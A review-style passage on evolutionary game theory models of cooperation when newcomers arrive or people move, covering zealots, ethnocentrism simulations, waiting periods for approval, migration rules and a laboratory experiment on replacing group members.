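When defectors earn much more than cooperators, zealots, who always cooperate, can make up half the population without persuading many learners to cooperate. When defectors earn only slightly more, learners copy cooperators almost as often as defectors, while the zealots never switch to defection. Zealots then need to make up only about 18% of the population for all the learners to cooperate.

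Zealous defectors have the same advantage. If a tenth of the population are zealous cooperators and another tenth zealous defectors, the share of cooperating learners in the right-hand column falls from 50% to 29%. A community that receives both kinds in equal numbers therefore benefits much less than one that receives only cooperators. In the acculturation model, the cooperating half makes up for this by being more productive.

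Arriving zealots would also need a steady supply of replacements. If their children learn like everyone else and all members are equally likely to die, zealots can remain 18% of the population only if 18% of all new members are zealots.

### Unequal influence and learning speed

A person can also learn normally but have little influence on others. *Cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma with two types of players* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2009) models a grid where some players are less influential than others. When a player considers copying a less influential neighbour, the usual chance of doing so is multiplied by a number w between 0 and 1. At w = 0.1, the player is a tenth as likely to copy that neighbour as an influential one with the same payoff. Both types begin with equal shares of cooperators and defectors, and nobody arrives, dies or changes type.

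The inequality helped cooperators, even though influential players were no more cooperative at the start. An influential cooperator's payoff rises as neighbours copy it and begin to help it, while an influential defector whose neighbours copy it has no one left to exploit. Influential cooperators therefore come to earn more than influential defectors, who may then copy any influential cooperators next to them.

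The effect was largest when each player had 24 neighbours. In a weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.05, cooperators died out if all players were equally influential or if the influential players were less than about twice as persuasive as the rest. With a larger difference, cooperators survived as long as the share of influential players was neither too small nor too large, and the best share was close to a fifth. With the largest differences, everybody cooperated at the best shares. The advantage disappeared when players made almost no mistakes in judging whom to copy.

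These results suggest that cooperation could benefit if residents copied a small, well-connected group more readily than they copied most newcomers. But an influential cooperator needs time to gather supporters, and turnover could interrupt this. The outcome would also depend on who was influential. In the acculturation model, efficient cooperators among the newcomers promote cooperation by setting an example. They would find this harder if newcomers had little influence, like the less influential group in Szabó and Szolnoki's model.

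Low influence and slow learning are easy to confuse because both reduce copying, but a newcomer can have one without the other. For example, a newcomer whom others rarely copy may still learn quickly from them. Szabó and Szolnoki mention earlier simulations in which differences in how actively players adopt strategies also supported cooperation. *Influence of strategy adaptation speed on network reciprocity* (Tanimoto, 2011) examines how the speed of adaptation affects the advantage cooperators get from playing within a network.

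Learning could also slow after a switch, if people give a new strategy some time before considering another. Such a pause would make no difference in a fully mixed one-shot game where people copy only higher earners, because everyone who switches becomes a defector and no defector would switch back. But residents at the edge of a cluster of efficient cooperators switch in both directions. A resident who has just begun to cooperate earns 4.9 in the example above, but would earn 6.7 if all the residents along the edge cooperated. A pause might keep the resident cooperating long enough for others to join in. It would equally delay the return to cooperation of those who had just started to defect, so simulations would be needed to determine which effect is stronger.

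*Better immigration* (Wu and Zhao, 2020) combines the prisoner's dilemma with arrivals on a changing network. Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags, multiple strategies*, describe its subject as the effectiveness of immigration. They criticise it and other early models of arrivals for allowing only unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. In such a model, a newcomer can only learn to switch between the two, and can't learn to cooperate only with people who cooperate in return, which is the kind of learning that makes cooperation last in the repeated game.

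Learning can also change people's attitudes instead of their strategies. *A network model of immigration* examines when "hosts" and "guests" form an integrated society and when they separate. Both groups seek prosperity by changing their links according to the payoffs of a game, and seek acceptance by adjusting their opinions to those of others. The outcome therefore depends partly on how fast people adjust their opinions compared with how fast they change their links. A newcomer who adjusts slowly may find other contacts before reaching any agreement with the hosts, and can then no longer learn from them.

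## Simulations in which people are treated by whether they are new

In the acculturation model, newcomers and residents may learn from different people, but anyone who cooperates does so with everybody around them. People can also decide whom to help by a visible label, such as an accent or a residence permit. This conditional strategy requires no memory and no knowledge of how the other person behaves, so people who use it cooperate fully with defectors who have the right label and give nothing to cooperators who don't.

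### Favouring one's own label

The best-known model of this kind is Hammond and Axelrod's model of ethnocentrism, published in 2006. It starts with an empty grid of 50 by 50 sites. Every individual has one of four labels and two fixed rules, one for neighbours with the same label and one for neighbours with a different label. Each round has four steps:

1. One newcomer, with a random label and random rules, enters at a random empty site.
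2. Everyone plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. Individuals start the round with a 12% chance of having a child. Helping a neighbour lowers this chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three.
3. Individuals who reproduce place the child on an empty site next to them. The child inherits the label and the rules, apart from rare mutations.
4. Each individual dies with a probability of 10%.

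The table gives the average shares over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Helps own label | Helps other labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentrism | Yes | No | 75% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Unconditional defection | No | No | 8% |
| Helping only other groups | No | Yes | 2% |

An individual surrounded by four cooperators of its own label has a 20% chance of reproducing, compared with 12% for a defector among defectors. Groups that help their own members therefore fill the grid faster. Ethnocentrics and unconditional cooperators do equally well until groups with different labels meet. The next table shows the chance of reproducing for an individual at the border between two groups, with three cooperating neighbours of its own label and one neighbour from the other group.

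| | Foreign neighbour is ethnocentric | Foreign neighbour cooperates with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | 18% | 21% |
| Unconditional cooperator | 17% | 20% |

The two groups face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each individual does better by refusing to help members of the other group, but both groups would do better if both helped. *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) likewise attributes ethnocentrics' success to exploiting cooperative members of other groups.

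### What the arrivals contribute

Arrivals start the population but have little effect on its final composition. Once the grid is full, about 1,600 individuals live on it and about 160 die in each round. The one newcomer per round takes less than 1% of the freed places, and children take the rest. Only a quarter of newcomers are ethnocentric, so the population's 75% ethnocentric share comes from reproduction.

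In later simulations with the same rules, the first arrivals mattered more than later ones. Unconditional cooperators gained a large early lead when the first 20 newcomers were all of their type, but 20 such newcomers in rounds 101 to 120 made almost no difference. In both cases, ethnocentrics dominated by about round 300, around the time the grid was full and the groups had met.

The labels in this model do not mark who is new. A newcomer has a one in four chance of sharing the label of the group it lands in, so ethnocentrics refuse to help three out of four newcomers, whether they are defectors or cooperators. A defector that arrives among four ethnocentrics has a 24% chance of reproducing if it shares their label and a 12% chance if it does not.

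### Protection or lost gains

One reading of these results is that discrimination protects cooperation, because people who help everyone would be exploited until none were left. The other is that discrimination confines cooperation within groups and wastes what the groups could gain from each other. Simulations that allow only some of the strategies help to separate the two:

| Strategies allowed | Cooperators | Defectors | Population |
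|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentrism and unconditional defection | 1,414 | 157 | 1,571 |
| Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection | 1,517 | 143 | 1,660 |

People who help everyone hold back the defectors just as well as ethnocentrics do, and the population is about 6% larger. Cooperation in Hammond and Axelrod's model therefore doesn't need discrimination to survive. This fits better with the second reading, that ethnocentrism spreads because it benefits the individual at the border.

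The protection comes from children living next to their parents. When individuals instead met four partners per round from the whole population, about 86% became unconditional defectors and only 10% were ethnocentric, even though everyone still had a label. On the grid, 89% of neighbours with the same label are relatives, meaning that both descend from the same newcomer. When some individuals could recognise relatives directly, those who helped only relatives made up 76% of the population and ethnocentrics 16%. The model is therefore mostly about helping family, and it gives weak support to claims about how people treat strangers.

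If the label works as a sign of kinship, ethnocentrism should weaken when families scatter. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) added movement to the model and found that ethnocentrism declined as individuals moved more often. The model also let them respond to each other as individuals instead of as group members, so the scattering of kin may not fully explain the decline.

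### A label that changes with time

In the 2021 model of Jeong and colleagues, the label does show who is new. Everyone who enters has the label "new", which changes to "approved" once they have lived in the community for longer than a set approval time. The community fills a grid of 200 by 200 sites. A person who helps a neighbour pays a cost c, and the neighbour gains 1 point. There are six strategies:

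| Strategy | Helps |
|---|---|
| Altruism | Everyone |
| Egoism | Nobody |
| Ethnocentrism | People with the same label as oneself |
| Cosmopolitanism | People with the other label |
| Neophilia | New members only |
| Altrocentrism | Approved members only |

Ethnocentrists and altrocentrists behave identically once they are approved. New ethnocentrists help one another, but new altrocentrists help approved members, who give them nothing in return.

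In each time step, people play with their four neighbours and may copy a neighbour who earned more. Then some people die. The risk of death starts at 0.05% per step. It rises by 0.08 percentage points after every step in which a person earns less than 2.7 points, and otherwise falls by 0.05 percentage points, down to a minimum of 0.01%. Earning 2.7 points takes at least three helpful neighbours. A newcomer with a random strategy fills each vacancy, and then members who have waited long enough become approved.

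Which strategy prevailed depended on both the cost of helping and the approval time:

| Approval time | Cost below about 0.073 | Cost between 0.073 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very short, such as 5 steps | Ethnocentrism | Egoism |
| Between about 20 and 39 steps | Altrocentrism | Altrocentrism |
| Very long | Several strategies coexist, with little cooperation | Several strategies coexist, with little cooperation |

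Egoists took over above a cost of 0.1. When Jeong and colleagues left out neophilia and altrocentrism, egoists took over above 0.073, the same cost at which cooperators die out on a plain grid without labels, deaths or arrivals. So ethnocentrism did not raise the cost at which cooperation fails, while altrocentrism raised it by about a third. This is the best evidence among these models that treating newcomers differently can protect cooperation.

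All these costs are low. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, cooperation survives even though helping costs a third of what the recipient gains, because children settle next to their parents. In Jeong and colleagues' model, unrelated newcomers fill the vacancies instead.

### How a waiting period works

Suppose an egoist arrives among four cooperators, whose other neighbours are all approved cooperators too. With c = 0.05, the payoffs are as follows.

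| The four neighbours are | Egoist earns | Each neighbour earns |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| Approved altrocentrists, while the egoist is new | 0.00 | 2.85 |
| Approved altrocentrists, after the egoist's approval | 4.00 | 2.80 |

Among altruists, the egoist immediately earns more than anyone nearby, and the neighbours may start to copy it. Among altrocentrists, it earns nothing at first and has a 68% chance of copying a neighbour in each step, so it will almost certainly become an altrocentrist before it can profit from egoism. The waiting period works because newcomers can learn during it, whereas a newcomer that never changed strategy would just start exploiting the neighbours later.

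A few steps would be enough for this in an established community. Jeong and colleagues attribute the need for longer approval times to the period when clusters of cooperators are still growing. An approved ethnocentrist at the corner of a cluster gets help only from the two approved neighbours and earns 2(1 − c), or 1.9 points, which is below the minimum. An altrocentrist in the same place also gets help from two new altrocentrists outside the cluster and earns 4 − 2c, or 3.9 points. Ethnocentric clusters therefore lose their corners unless the people around them are approved quickly.

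The model's death rates may explain why neither a very short nor a very long wait for approval works for altrocentrists. People who never earn the minimum live for about 43 steps on average. If approval takes 5 steps, almost nine in ten of those alive at any time have been approved, and the egoists among them can exploit any altrocentrist they live next to. If it takes 26 steps, fewer than half have been approved. But fewer newcomers survive a longer wait without help. About 74% survive 26 steps, half survive 40, and fewer than 2% survive 100.

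Jeong and colleagues found that the best approval time was shorter when the risk of death from poverty rose faster. They conclude that naturalisation procedures have an optimal length, at which society as a whole can benefit most. Their simulations show this only for a community in which newcomers have no other source of income, and a time step doesn't correspond to any number of months or years.

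They also describe altrocentrism as egalitarian, but it is egalitarian only among approved members. With c = 0.05, a new altrocentrist next to four approved ones loses 0.2 points per step and receives nothing. Approved members prosper partly because newcomers help them without being helped in return.

We also can't tell from these simulations how many newcomers such a community could absorb, because arrivals always equal deaths. When everyone earns enough, only about four of the 40,000 members die per step, so hardly anyone is new. With a larger inflow, more approved members would have two or more new neighbours. If those newcomers did not help, the approved members would earn less than 2 points and their risk of death would rise. Jeong and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Hadzibeganovic and Xia in which the arrival rate predicted the share of ethnocentrics fairly well, so the rate probably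 matters here too.

### Newcomers who favour one another

Newcomers can discriminate as well. In simulations on a grid, some immigrants cooperated only with their kin and defected against everyone else. Those who could move stopped moving once they had enough kin beside them. Immigrants with this "collective" strategy survived more often than the others because they formed clusters in which they helped one another.

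We can infer little about cooperation among residents from the survival of newcomers who play the collective strategy, because these newcomers do not help residents. The three linked newcomers in Miller and Knowles's simulations also supported one another, but they contributed to every game they took part in, including those with residents. Residents who copied them started to cooperate with everyone, whereas residents who copied the collective strategy would start to favour their own kin. Under separation in the acculturation model, newcomers learn only from one another, but their contributions still benefit the residents next to them.

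### Hostility to everyone from outside

Some ants discriminate more harshly than by just withholding help. In *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty model *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a species without queens. Its smaller ants work and reproduce. Some larger ants are defectors that only reproduce and live off the others' work, and a colony without workers collapses.

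In this model, residents recognise every ant from another colony as foreign and kill it with probability h, whether it is a worker or a cheater. Arrivals that survive become ordinary members, and residents never attack the cheaters born in their own colony.

Such indiscriminate killing can still help cooperators because cheaters migrate far more often than workers. Field data suggest that roughly one cheater in a hundred leaves each generation, compared with one worker in a hundred thousand. A colony that is half cheaters would therefore send out about a thousand cheaters for every worker.

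Consider two identical colonies. Without hostility, each receives as many ants of either type as it loses, so migration changes nothing. With hostility, a fraction h of the emigrants is not replaced. If cheaters leave at a rate μD and workers at a rate μC, the colony's cheaters suffer an extra loss of

h(μD − μC).

This loss has to outweigh what cheaters gain from the game. In Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, a worker gets a payoff of 1 among workers and −0.01 among cheaters, while a cheater gets 1.5 among workers and 0 among cheaters. If the extra loss exceeds 0.01, a few workers can multiply among cheaters, and a collapsing pair of colonies can recover. If it exceeds 0.5, cheaters can't invade a colony of workers.

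At the migration rates from the field, the extra loss is at most about 0.01, even if residents kill every arrival. That is barely enough to meet the first condition and fifty times too small to meet the second. The model can explain why these ants survive, but not why a colony would be free of cheaters. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty also found that, with hostility, some pairs of unequal colonies survived at lower rates of cheater migration than they would have needed without it.

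If workers and cheaters migrate at the same rate, the extra loss is zero and both colonies die out, however hostile the residents are. Hostility protects cooperation here only because migrating is a reliable sign of being a cheater. It also does the colonies very little harm, since workers rarely migrate and so few are killed by mistake.

The ants are more aggressive towards neighbouring colonies than towards distant ones. In simulations of five colonies in a ring, this pattern prevented extinction at lower rates of cheater migration than the opposite pattern. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this pattern also made residents more hostile on average. Nine in ten arrivals came from neighbouring colonies, so residents killed 72.5% of all arrivals when they were harsher on neighbours and 52.5% when they were harsher on distant ants. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty attribute the result to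 this difference. A test with equal average hostility would show whether it matters which ants the residents attack.

### When exclusion helps and when it backfires

Human newcomers may be more cooperative than residents, less cooperative, or about the same. The earlier example of a fully mixed community, in which people meet for four rounds and either play tit for tat or always defect, shows how much this matters. If residents turn away a fixed share of all newcomers without knowing how they would behave, the arrival rate relative to the speed of imitation, m/k, falls by the same share.

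| Residents at the start | Newcomers | m/k without exclusion | Result | Result if residents turn away half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | All defect | 0.20 | Cooperation collapses | 84% cooperate |
| Cooperate | All defect | 0.07 | 90% cooperate | 95% cooperate |
| Defect | All play tit for tat | 0.015 | Everyone cooperates | Fewer than 10% cooperate |

In the top row, excluding newcomers preserves cooperation. In the middle row, cooperation was not at risk, and residents gain five percentage points by turning away half of the people who wanted to join. In the bottom row, exclusion keeps the community defecting. A rule based on newness can't adapt to these differences because it doesn't depend on what the newcomers do.

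Longer relationships also help cooperation. If people meet for ten rounds instead of four, tit for tat gains a much larger lead over defection, so imitation speeds up. With the inflow of defectors in the top row, about 93% of the community then cooperates without any exclusion. In the bottom row, defecting residents would have to turn away about 80% of cooperative newcomers to keep cooperation from spreading, compared with a third when people meet for four rounds.

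## Models of movement within a population

Players can avoid defectors by turning newcomers away or by moving away from defectors already nearby. Most evolutionary models of "migration" concern movement within a population. Such movement changes only who meets whom, so these models isolate one part of what happens when somebody arrives.

Early work suggested that movement mostly helps defectors. *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, 2007) describes two studies from the early 1990s in which roving defectors invaded a population of tit-for-tat players by leaving for new victims before anyone could retaliate. In a 2004 model by Aktipis, cooperators moved away from any partner who had defected, and they could invade a population of defectors.

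### Random movement

In the model by Vainstein and colleagues, players move at random and do not retaliate. Equal numbers of cooperators and defectors start at random sites on a 100-by-100 grid, with some sites left empty. In each step, every player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma (b = 1.4) with up to four neighbours and copies the best earner nearby. Each player also picks one of the four neighbouring sites at random and, if it is empty, moves there with probability m.

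When copying came before moving and the grid was 70% full, about 20% of people cooperated if nobody could move. Slight movement raised this share, but cooperators died out once m exceeded about 0.33. Empty sites shield small groups of cooperators but also stop successful groups from spreading, so a little movement can help cooperators spread. On sparsely filled grids, any movement destroyed cooperation, because wandering defectors reached the small groups that had survived in isolation.

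Cooperators did much better when people moved after playing and before copying. With this order, raising the mobility m on a grid 24% full changed the outcome from all defectors to all cooperators. Two adjacent cooperators could even take over a population of defectors, and their chances grew with m unless the grid was too crowded for anyone to move.

The outcome depends on whether people move before they copy their neighbours. Two neighbouring cooperators earn 1 point each, while every defector beside one of them earns 1.4. If people copy at once, the cooperators switch to defection. But if one cooperator first steps directly away from the other onto an empty site, its new neighbours are defectors who had no cooperator beside them. They earned nothing, so they copy the cooperator, which has 1 point. Movement helps here because people carry their earnings to neighbours who did not see how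 they were earned, which is a fragile basis for a general claim that random movement favours cooperation.

Later work also suggests that movement can either help or hurt cooperation. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) notes that clusters of cooperators may "evaporate" as their members wander off, although movement also reduces competition for local resources. According to *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), clusters can absorb wandering defectors, so random movement may raise cooperation unless the movement is extremely fast or the population is too sparse.

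Very fast movement resembles full mixing. Perc and Szolnoki describe a model by Droz and colleagues in which only influential players move. If these players move too fast, influential cooperators leave their followers before benefiting from them, and influential defectors leave before they stop gaining from the players they have converted to defection. Cooperation did best when the influential players moved at a moderate speed.

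### Moving towards higher payoffs

In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, Helbing and Yu (2009) model people who choose where to move on a grid with half its sites empty. Before copying anyone, each person works out what they would earn at every empty site up to M steps away in each direction, and moves to the best one if they would earn more there than at their current site. With M = 5, they search an 11-by-11 square. The person then copies the best-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more. With a probability of 5%, the person instead gets a random strategy, which is defection 95% of the time.

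In Helbing and Yu's simulations, with T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, almost all players defected when they could copy others but not move. When they could move but not copy, large clusters of defectors formed. When they could do both, cooperators formed clusters with a few defectors at the edges.

This is surprising, because the search seems to help defectors more. An empty site next to three cooperators is worth 3 points to a cooperator and 3.9 to a defector. But the three neighbours each gain another point if a cooperator moves in and nothing if a defector does, so they have a reason to stay only if the newcomer cooperates.

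To see what happens after an invasion, Helbing and Yu put one defector in the middle of a cluster of 481 people. Defection spread at first. Cooperators near the edge then moved away, and the cluster split into smaller ones with the defectors on the outside. Many of the defectors there copied cooperators who earned more.

Cooperation also emerged in another set of simulations, in which everybody defected at first and random relocations kept breaking up clusters. In one run, almost nothing changed for nearly 20,000 steps. Then a few people who had randomly become cooperators happened to be neighbours, and cooperators soon formed a large majority. All 50 runs ended with a high level of cooperation, though at very different times. With more randomness, affecting 10% or 20% of people per step, the change often took fewer than 200 steps.

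The rule makes the strong assumption that players know exactly what they would earn at dozens of sites and give up nothing to find out. Helbing and Yu defend this by arguing that players often give up little to try out a neighbourhood compared with what is at stake.

### Leaving after a bad encounter

Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, considered that too strong an assumption. Their players know only what their latest partner did. In each round, two neighbours on a half-empty grid play once:

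| The pair | Who moves |
|---|---|
| Two cooperators | Nobody |
| A cooperator and a defector | The cooperator |
| Two defectors | One of them, chosen at random |

The mover goes to a random empty site within a given distance, if there is one. After a number of rounds, everyone compares their total payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour.

The outcome depended mostly on how many games people played before they copied one another. If each person played about once or more between rounds of copying, cooperators had time to gather and usually took over, as long as cooperating was not too costly. Defectors kept driving one another away until most were isolated, with nobody to exploit. A defector that reached the edge of a cluster soon copied the cooperators there. If people copied much more often than they played, most cooperators switched to defection before they could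 find one another.

Wu and colleagues found that cooperation did best when people moved a single step. When people could jump to any empty site on the grid, cooperation survived under fewer conditions, although still far more than without movement. A long jump helps a cooperator get away, but it also lets a dissatisfied defector land in a gap inside a distant cluster. Ichinose, Saito and colleagues (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion about long-distance moves that respond to a person's circumstances, in *Adaptive long-range migration promotes cooperation under tempting conditions*. The two results are compatible, since long jumps were also better than no movement in Wu and colleagues' model.

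Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a cooperator must be exploited before it moves, and because it chooses its new site blindly, it may end up going back and forth between two bad neighbourhoods. Players who knew more could avoid this. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2012), players earn a reputation by cooperating and tend to leave neighbourhoods where reputations are poor. This promoted cooperation in fairly dense populations if the temptation to defect was not very large, and it worked better the more strongly players reacted to reputation.

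Defectors can adapt too. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013), mobility evolves together with cooperativeness. Cooperation survives, but defectors permanently chase cooperators, who flee from them.

### When moving has a cost

In *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022) let players gain or lose mobility during a public goods game on a grid. Ordinary cooperators and defectors never move. Mobile cooperators and defectors move to a random empty site next to them whenever fewer than half their neighbours cooperate, or when they have no neighbours. They lose 0.08 points for being mobile even when they stay put, because they have to keep watching the neighbourhood. Any player can copy a neighbour's mobility along with the choice to cooperate or defect.

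Mobility helped most in sparse populations. When only a quarter of the sites were occupied and nobody could move, about half the people cooperated almost regardless of the multiplication factor. That share largely reflected the luck of the starting arrangement rather than the strength of cooperation, because the population consisted of small islands that had no contact with each other and each ended up all cooperating or all defecting. Mobile players connected the islands, and cooperation rose well above half. It did not become universal, because a few isolated groups of immobile defectors never met anyone better to copy.

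At a density of 65%, mobility harmed cooperation if the multiplication factor was low. Around this density, there are just enough people for chains of neighbours to cross the whole grid, so successful cooperation can spread everywhere, while the gaps still limit exploitation. Mobile players clumped together, which opened up gaps elsewhere and broke the chains. In one example, the share of adjacent pairs of sites that were both occupied rose from 42% to 60%.

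The cost of moving affected cooperators and defectors differently. Mobile defectors survived only in crowded populations with a moderate multiplication factor, and immobile defectors had an advantage over them even when moving had no cost. A mobile defector often moves next to an immobile one with the same payoff and copies it half the time, while an immobile defector surrounded by other immobile defectors has no other strategy to copy.

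Mobile cooperators did well at first because they could escape defectors. Once the defectors had gone, mobility still reduced their payoffs but was no longer useful, so many copied immobile cooperators, who earned slightly more. A cooperative community may therefore contain few people who are ready to move, even if such people helped to establish it. All this assumes that mobility reduces payoffs only modestly. If the reduction is too large, hardly anyone stays mobile and the population behaves like one in which nobody can move.

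### Movement between groups

Random and responsive movement also have different effects when people live in separate groups. Frequent random migration makes the groups more alike, as on Schweitzer and Behera's islands. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* describes simulations by Ichinose and Arita in which people instead left groups where they did badly. Cooperators in groups full of defectors earned least, so they left most often, which made the groups more different from each other.

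Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, derived formulas for such a rule, using the island model with very many groups. Members play a public goods game in which a cooperator pays c to produce a benefit b, shared equally by the players. At each step, one group, picked at random, produces a child, whose parent is more likely to be a member with a high payoff. The child takes the place of a random member of its own group or, if it migrates, of a random member of another. Defectors' children migrate at a fixed low rate. A cooperator's child has an additional chance of migrating, proportional to

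α(1 − y)^γ,

where y is the share of cooperators in the parent's group. The number γ measures tolerance. In a group with 10% defectors, the expression is 0.32α for γ = 0.5 and only 0.001α for γ = 3.

Kroumi asks when a single cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than it would be by pure chance. If the fixed migration rate is very low, b/c has to exceed

n × [1 − (α/c)(2 − γ) / (3γ(γ + 1))],

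where n is the number of players in a game. With five players and α = c, this gives:

| Tolerance γ | b/c that cooperators need |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Any |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 |

With five players, the dilemma disappears once the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) reaches 5, but sensitive cooperators can spread at ratios well below 5. Sensitive cooperators that react only once defectors are numerous do slightly worse than if they had never reacted. Sensitivity stops mattering if everyone migrates often.

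Kroumi attributes the benefit to cooperators who escape from defectors and gather in better groups. The rules of the model point to a different cause. Every group produces children equally often, however much its members earn, so a group of cooperators doesn't outgrow a group of defectors. What counts is whose place the child takes. Suppose half the population cooperates:

| Cooperators in the parent's group | Chance that the child replaces a defector if it stays | If it migrates |
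|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |

Cooperators become more common when their children leave mostly cooperative groups, and less common when their children leave mostly defecting ones. Sensitive cooperators do better because a few defectors are enough to make their children leave groups that are still largely cooperative. The top row of the earlier table supports this explanation. Cooperators are favoured there even if their help is worth almost nothing, so their migration must be what spreads them. The formula is good evidence that a difference in migration can decide the outcome, but only weak evidence that cooperators succeed by escaping defectors.

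### When cooperators are more inclined to migrate

In most of these models, everyone follows the same rule for moving. Savvateev and Stark instead connect cooperation with an inclination to migrate. Members of a population play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and those who earn more have more descendants. Savvateev and Stark show how the inclination to migrate can give cooperators higher fitness. Above a threshold that depends on the payoffs of the game, only cooperators remain in the long run.

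A simplified version shows how such a threshold can arise. With the standard payoffs, defectors earn 1 + ρ more points per game than cooperators when a share ρ of the population cooperates. In this version, the inclination to migrate is worth g points to every cooperator and nothing to defectors. Cooperators still die out if g is below 1, settle at a share of g − 1 if g is between 1 and 2, and take over completely if g is above 2.

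The result therefore depends on cooperators being more inclined to migrate, because the extra fitness would go to defectors if they were the ones who tended to move. In the ants that Das Bairagya and Chakraborty modelled, for example, cheaters leave far more often than workers. Vainstein and colleagues also mention a model by Koella in which cooperation and migration both evolved, producing altruists who stayed close to home and egoists who spread widely.

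These models most resemble the models of arrivals, because people who move differ systematically from those who stay. The migrants who reach a new community are therefore a different mix of people from their home population, even if nobody selects them on the way.

### What carries over to arrivals

One of Helbing and Yu's results about movement is nearly a result about arrivals. In their harshest simulations, they move 5% of people to random empty sites at each step and also assign new strategies at random. If the same people get both, as the description suggests, each of them is indistinguishable from a newcomer who replaces a departing member. Newcomers then replace 5% of the community at each step, and most people still cooperate even though 95% of the newcomers are defectors. This result depends on everyone, including the newcomers, being able to search for a better place.

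Newcomers also benefit from settling together, as cooperators do in Helbing and Yu's model. In that model, random changes in an all-defector population of 481 people create about one new cooperator per step, but it takes a long time for several to appear side by side. The three newcomers in Miller and Knowles's simulations avoid this wait because they are already linked.

Density affects cooperation in both literatures, and arrivals change density. When players could not move, Vainstein and colleagues found 20% cooperation on a grid 70% full and 52% on one 90% full. Even newcomers identical to the residents could therefore alter cooperation by filling gaps. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because immobile players in Lee and colleagues' public goods game did best at a density of about 60%.

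Crowding also limits how far we can apply findings about movement. The grid in the acculturation model of Lütz and colleagues is about 99.5% full, so if the gaps are scattered at random, only about 2% of people have an empty site beside them. Movement rules that work on a half-empty grid would rarely apply there.

Unlike an arrival, a move can't introduce a strategy that nobody in the population has. Newcomers may also lack the means of escape that these models give everyone, because they may have nowhere else to live, no permit to move or no other contacts. In Wu and colleagues' model, a cooperator with no empty site within reach has to stay and be exploited further. A cooperative newcomer whom a community places among defectors is in the same position and may soon learn to defect.

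If only residents can move, the effect on cooperation is uncertain. Residents who leave when newcomers defect protect themselves and keep their clusters together, but those newcomers then lose the examples from which they could have learned to cooperate. In the acculturation model, newcomers do learn this from residents when the payoff for cooperation is high enough.

Models of movement could also improve a weak point in models of arrivals, which usually set the share of cooperators among newcomers by assumption. The reason people leave home partly determines that share. Take a fully mixed population in which a share x cooperates and people leave by the rule of Wu and colleagues. Pairs of a cooperator and a defector form with probability 2x(1 − x), and each sends away a cooperator. Pairs of defectors form with probability (1 − x)², and each sends away a defector. The share of cooperators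 among those who leave is then

2x / (1 + x),

which is always higher than x unless everyone at home already behaves alike. A population with 20% cooperators sends out 33%, and one with 50% sends out 67%. People who flee exploitation would on average be more cooperative than the neighbours they left behind, while people who leave in search of new victims, like the roving defectors of the early models, would be less so.

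## Laboratory experiments on replacing group members

The models so far assume a rule for how people change their behaviour, usually copying someone who earns more. In a laboratory, researchers can observe what people do. They pay participants according to their choices in a game, change who belongs to the group and record what happens next. They can also choose at random who moves, which separates the effect of an arrival from people's reasons for leaving home. Most participants are students who play for an hour or two, so the experiments capture first reactions better than slow adaptation.

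### Two strangers in a group of four

McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, had 192 students play in groups of four. In each of ten periods, every player privately chose an effort level, a whole number from 1 to 7. Each player's earnings depended on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. The table gives some of the payoffs in dollars.

| Player's choice | Lowest choice in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
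|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | – | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | – | – | 3.50 |

A quarter of the students then played ten more periods with the same partners. For the others, the computer swapped two random members of each group for two people from another group. Each new group consisted of two pairs, and each pair saw the other as the newcomers. All the students had equal experience and came from the same pool, so the newcomers differed from the residents only in being unfamiliar.

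In some groups, neither pair knew how the other had played before. In others, one pair or both saw a full record of the other pair's choices and of the lowest choice in their old group.

| Second half of the experiment | Average choice |
|---|---|
| Same four people | 6.85 |
| Two newcomers, no records | 5.86 |
| Two newcomers, one pair sees the other's record | 6.13 |
| Two newcomers, both pairs see the records | 6.38 |

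Newcomers reduced trust as well as performance. In a questionnaire before the second half, when people had not yet seen a newcomer make a choice, trust averaged 3.37 in groups with newcomers and no records, compared with 3.95 in unchanged groups.

McCarter and Sheremeta conclude that the loss of trust fully explains the worse performance, but it appears to explain only part of it. Each extra point of trust was associated with a choice about 0.26 higher, so the drop in trust would account for roughly 0.15 of the 0.99 difference between the two conditions. They also conclude that records help only if both sides have them. That conclusion is uncertain too, because the result with one informed pair is about halfway between the other two results and doesn't differ significantly from either.

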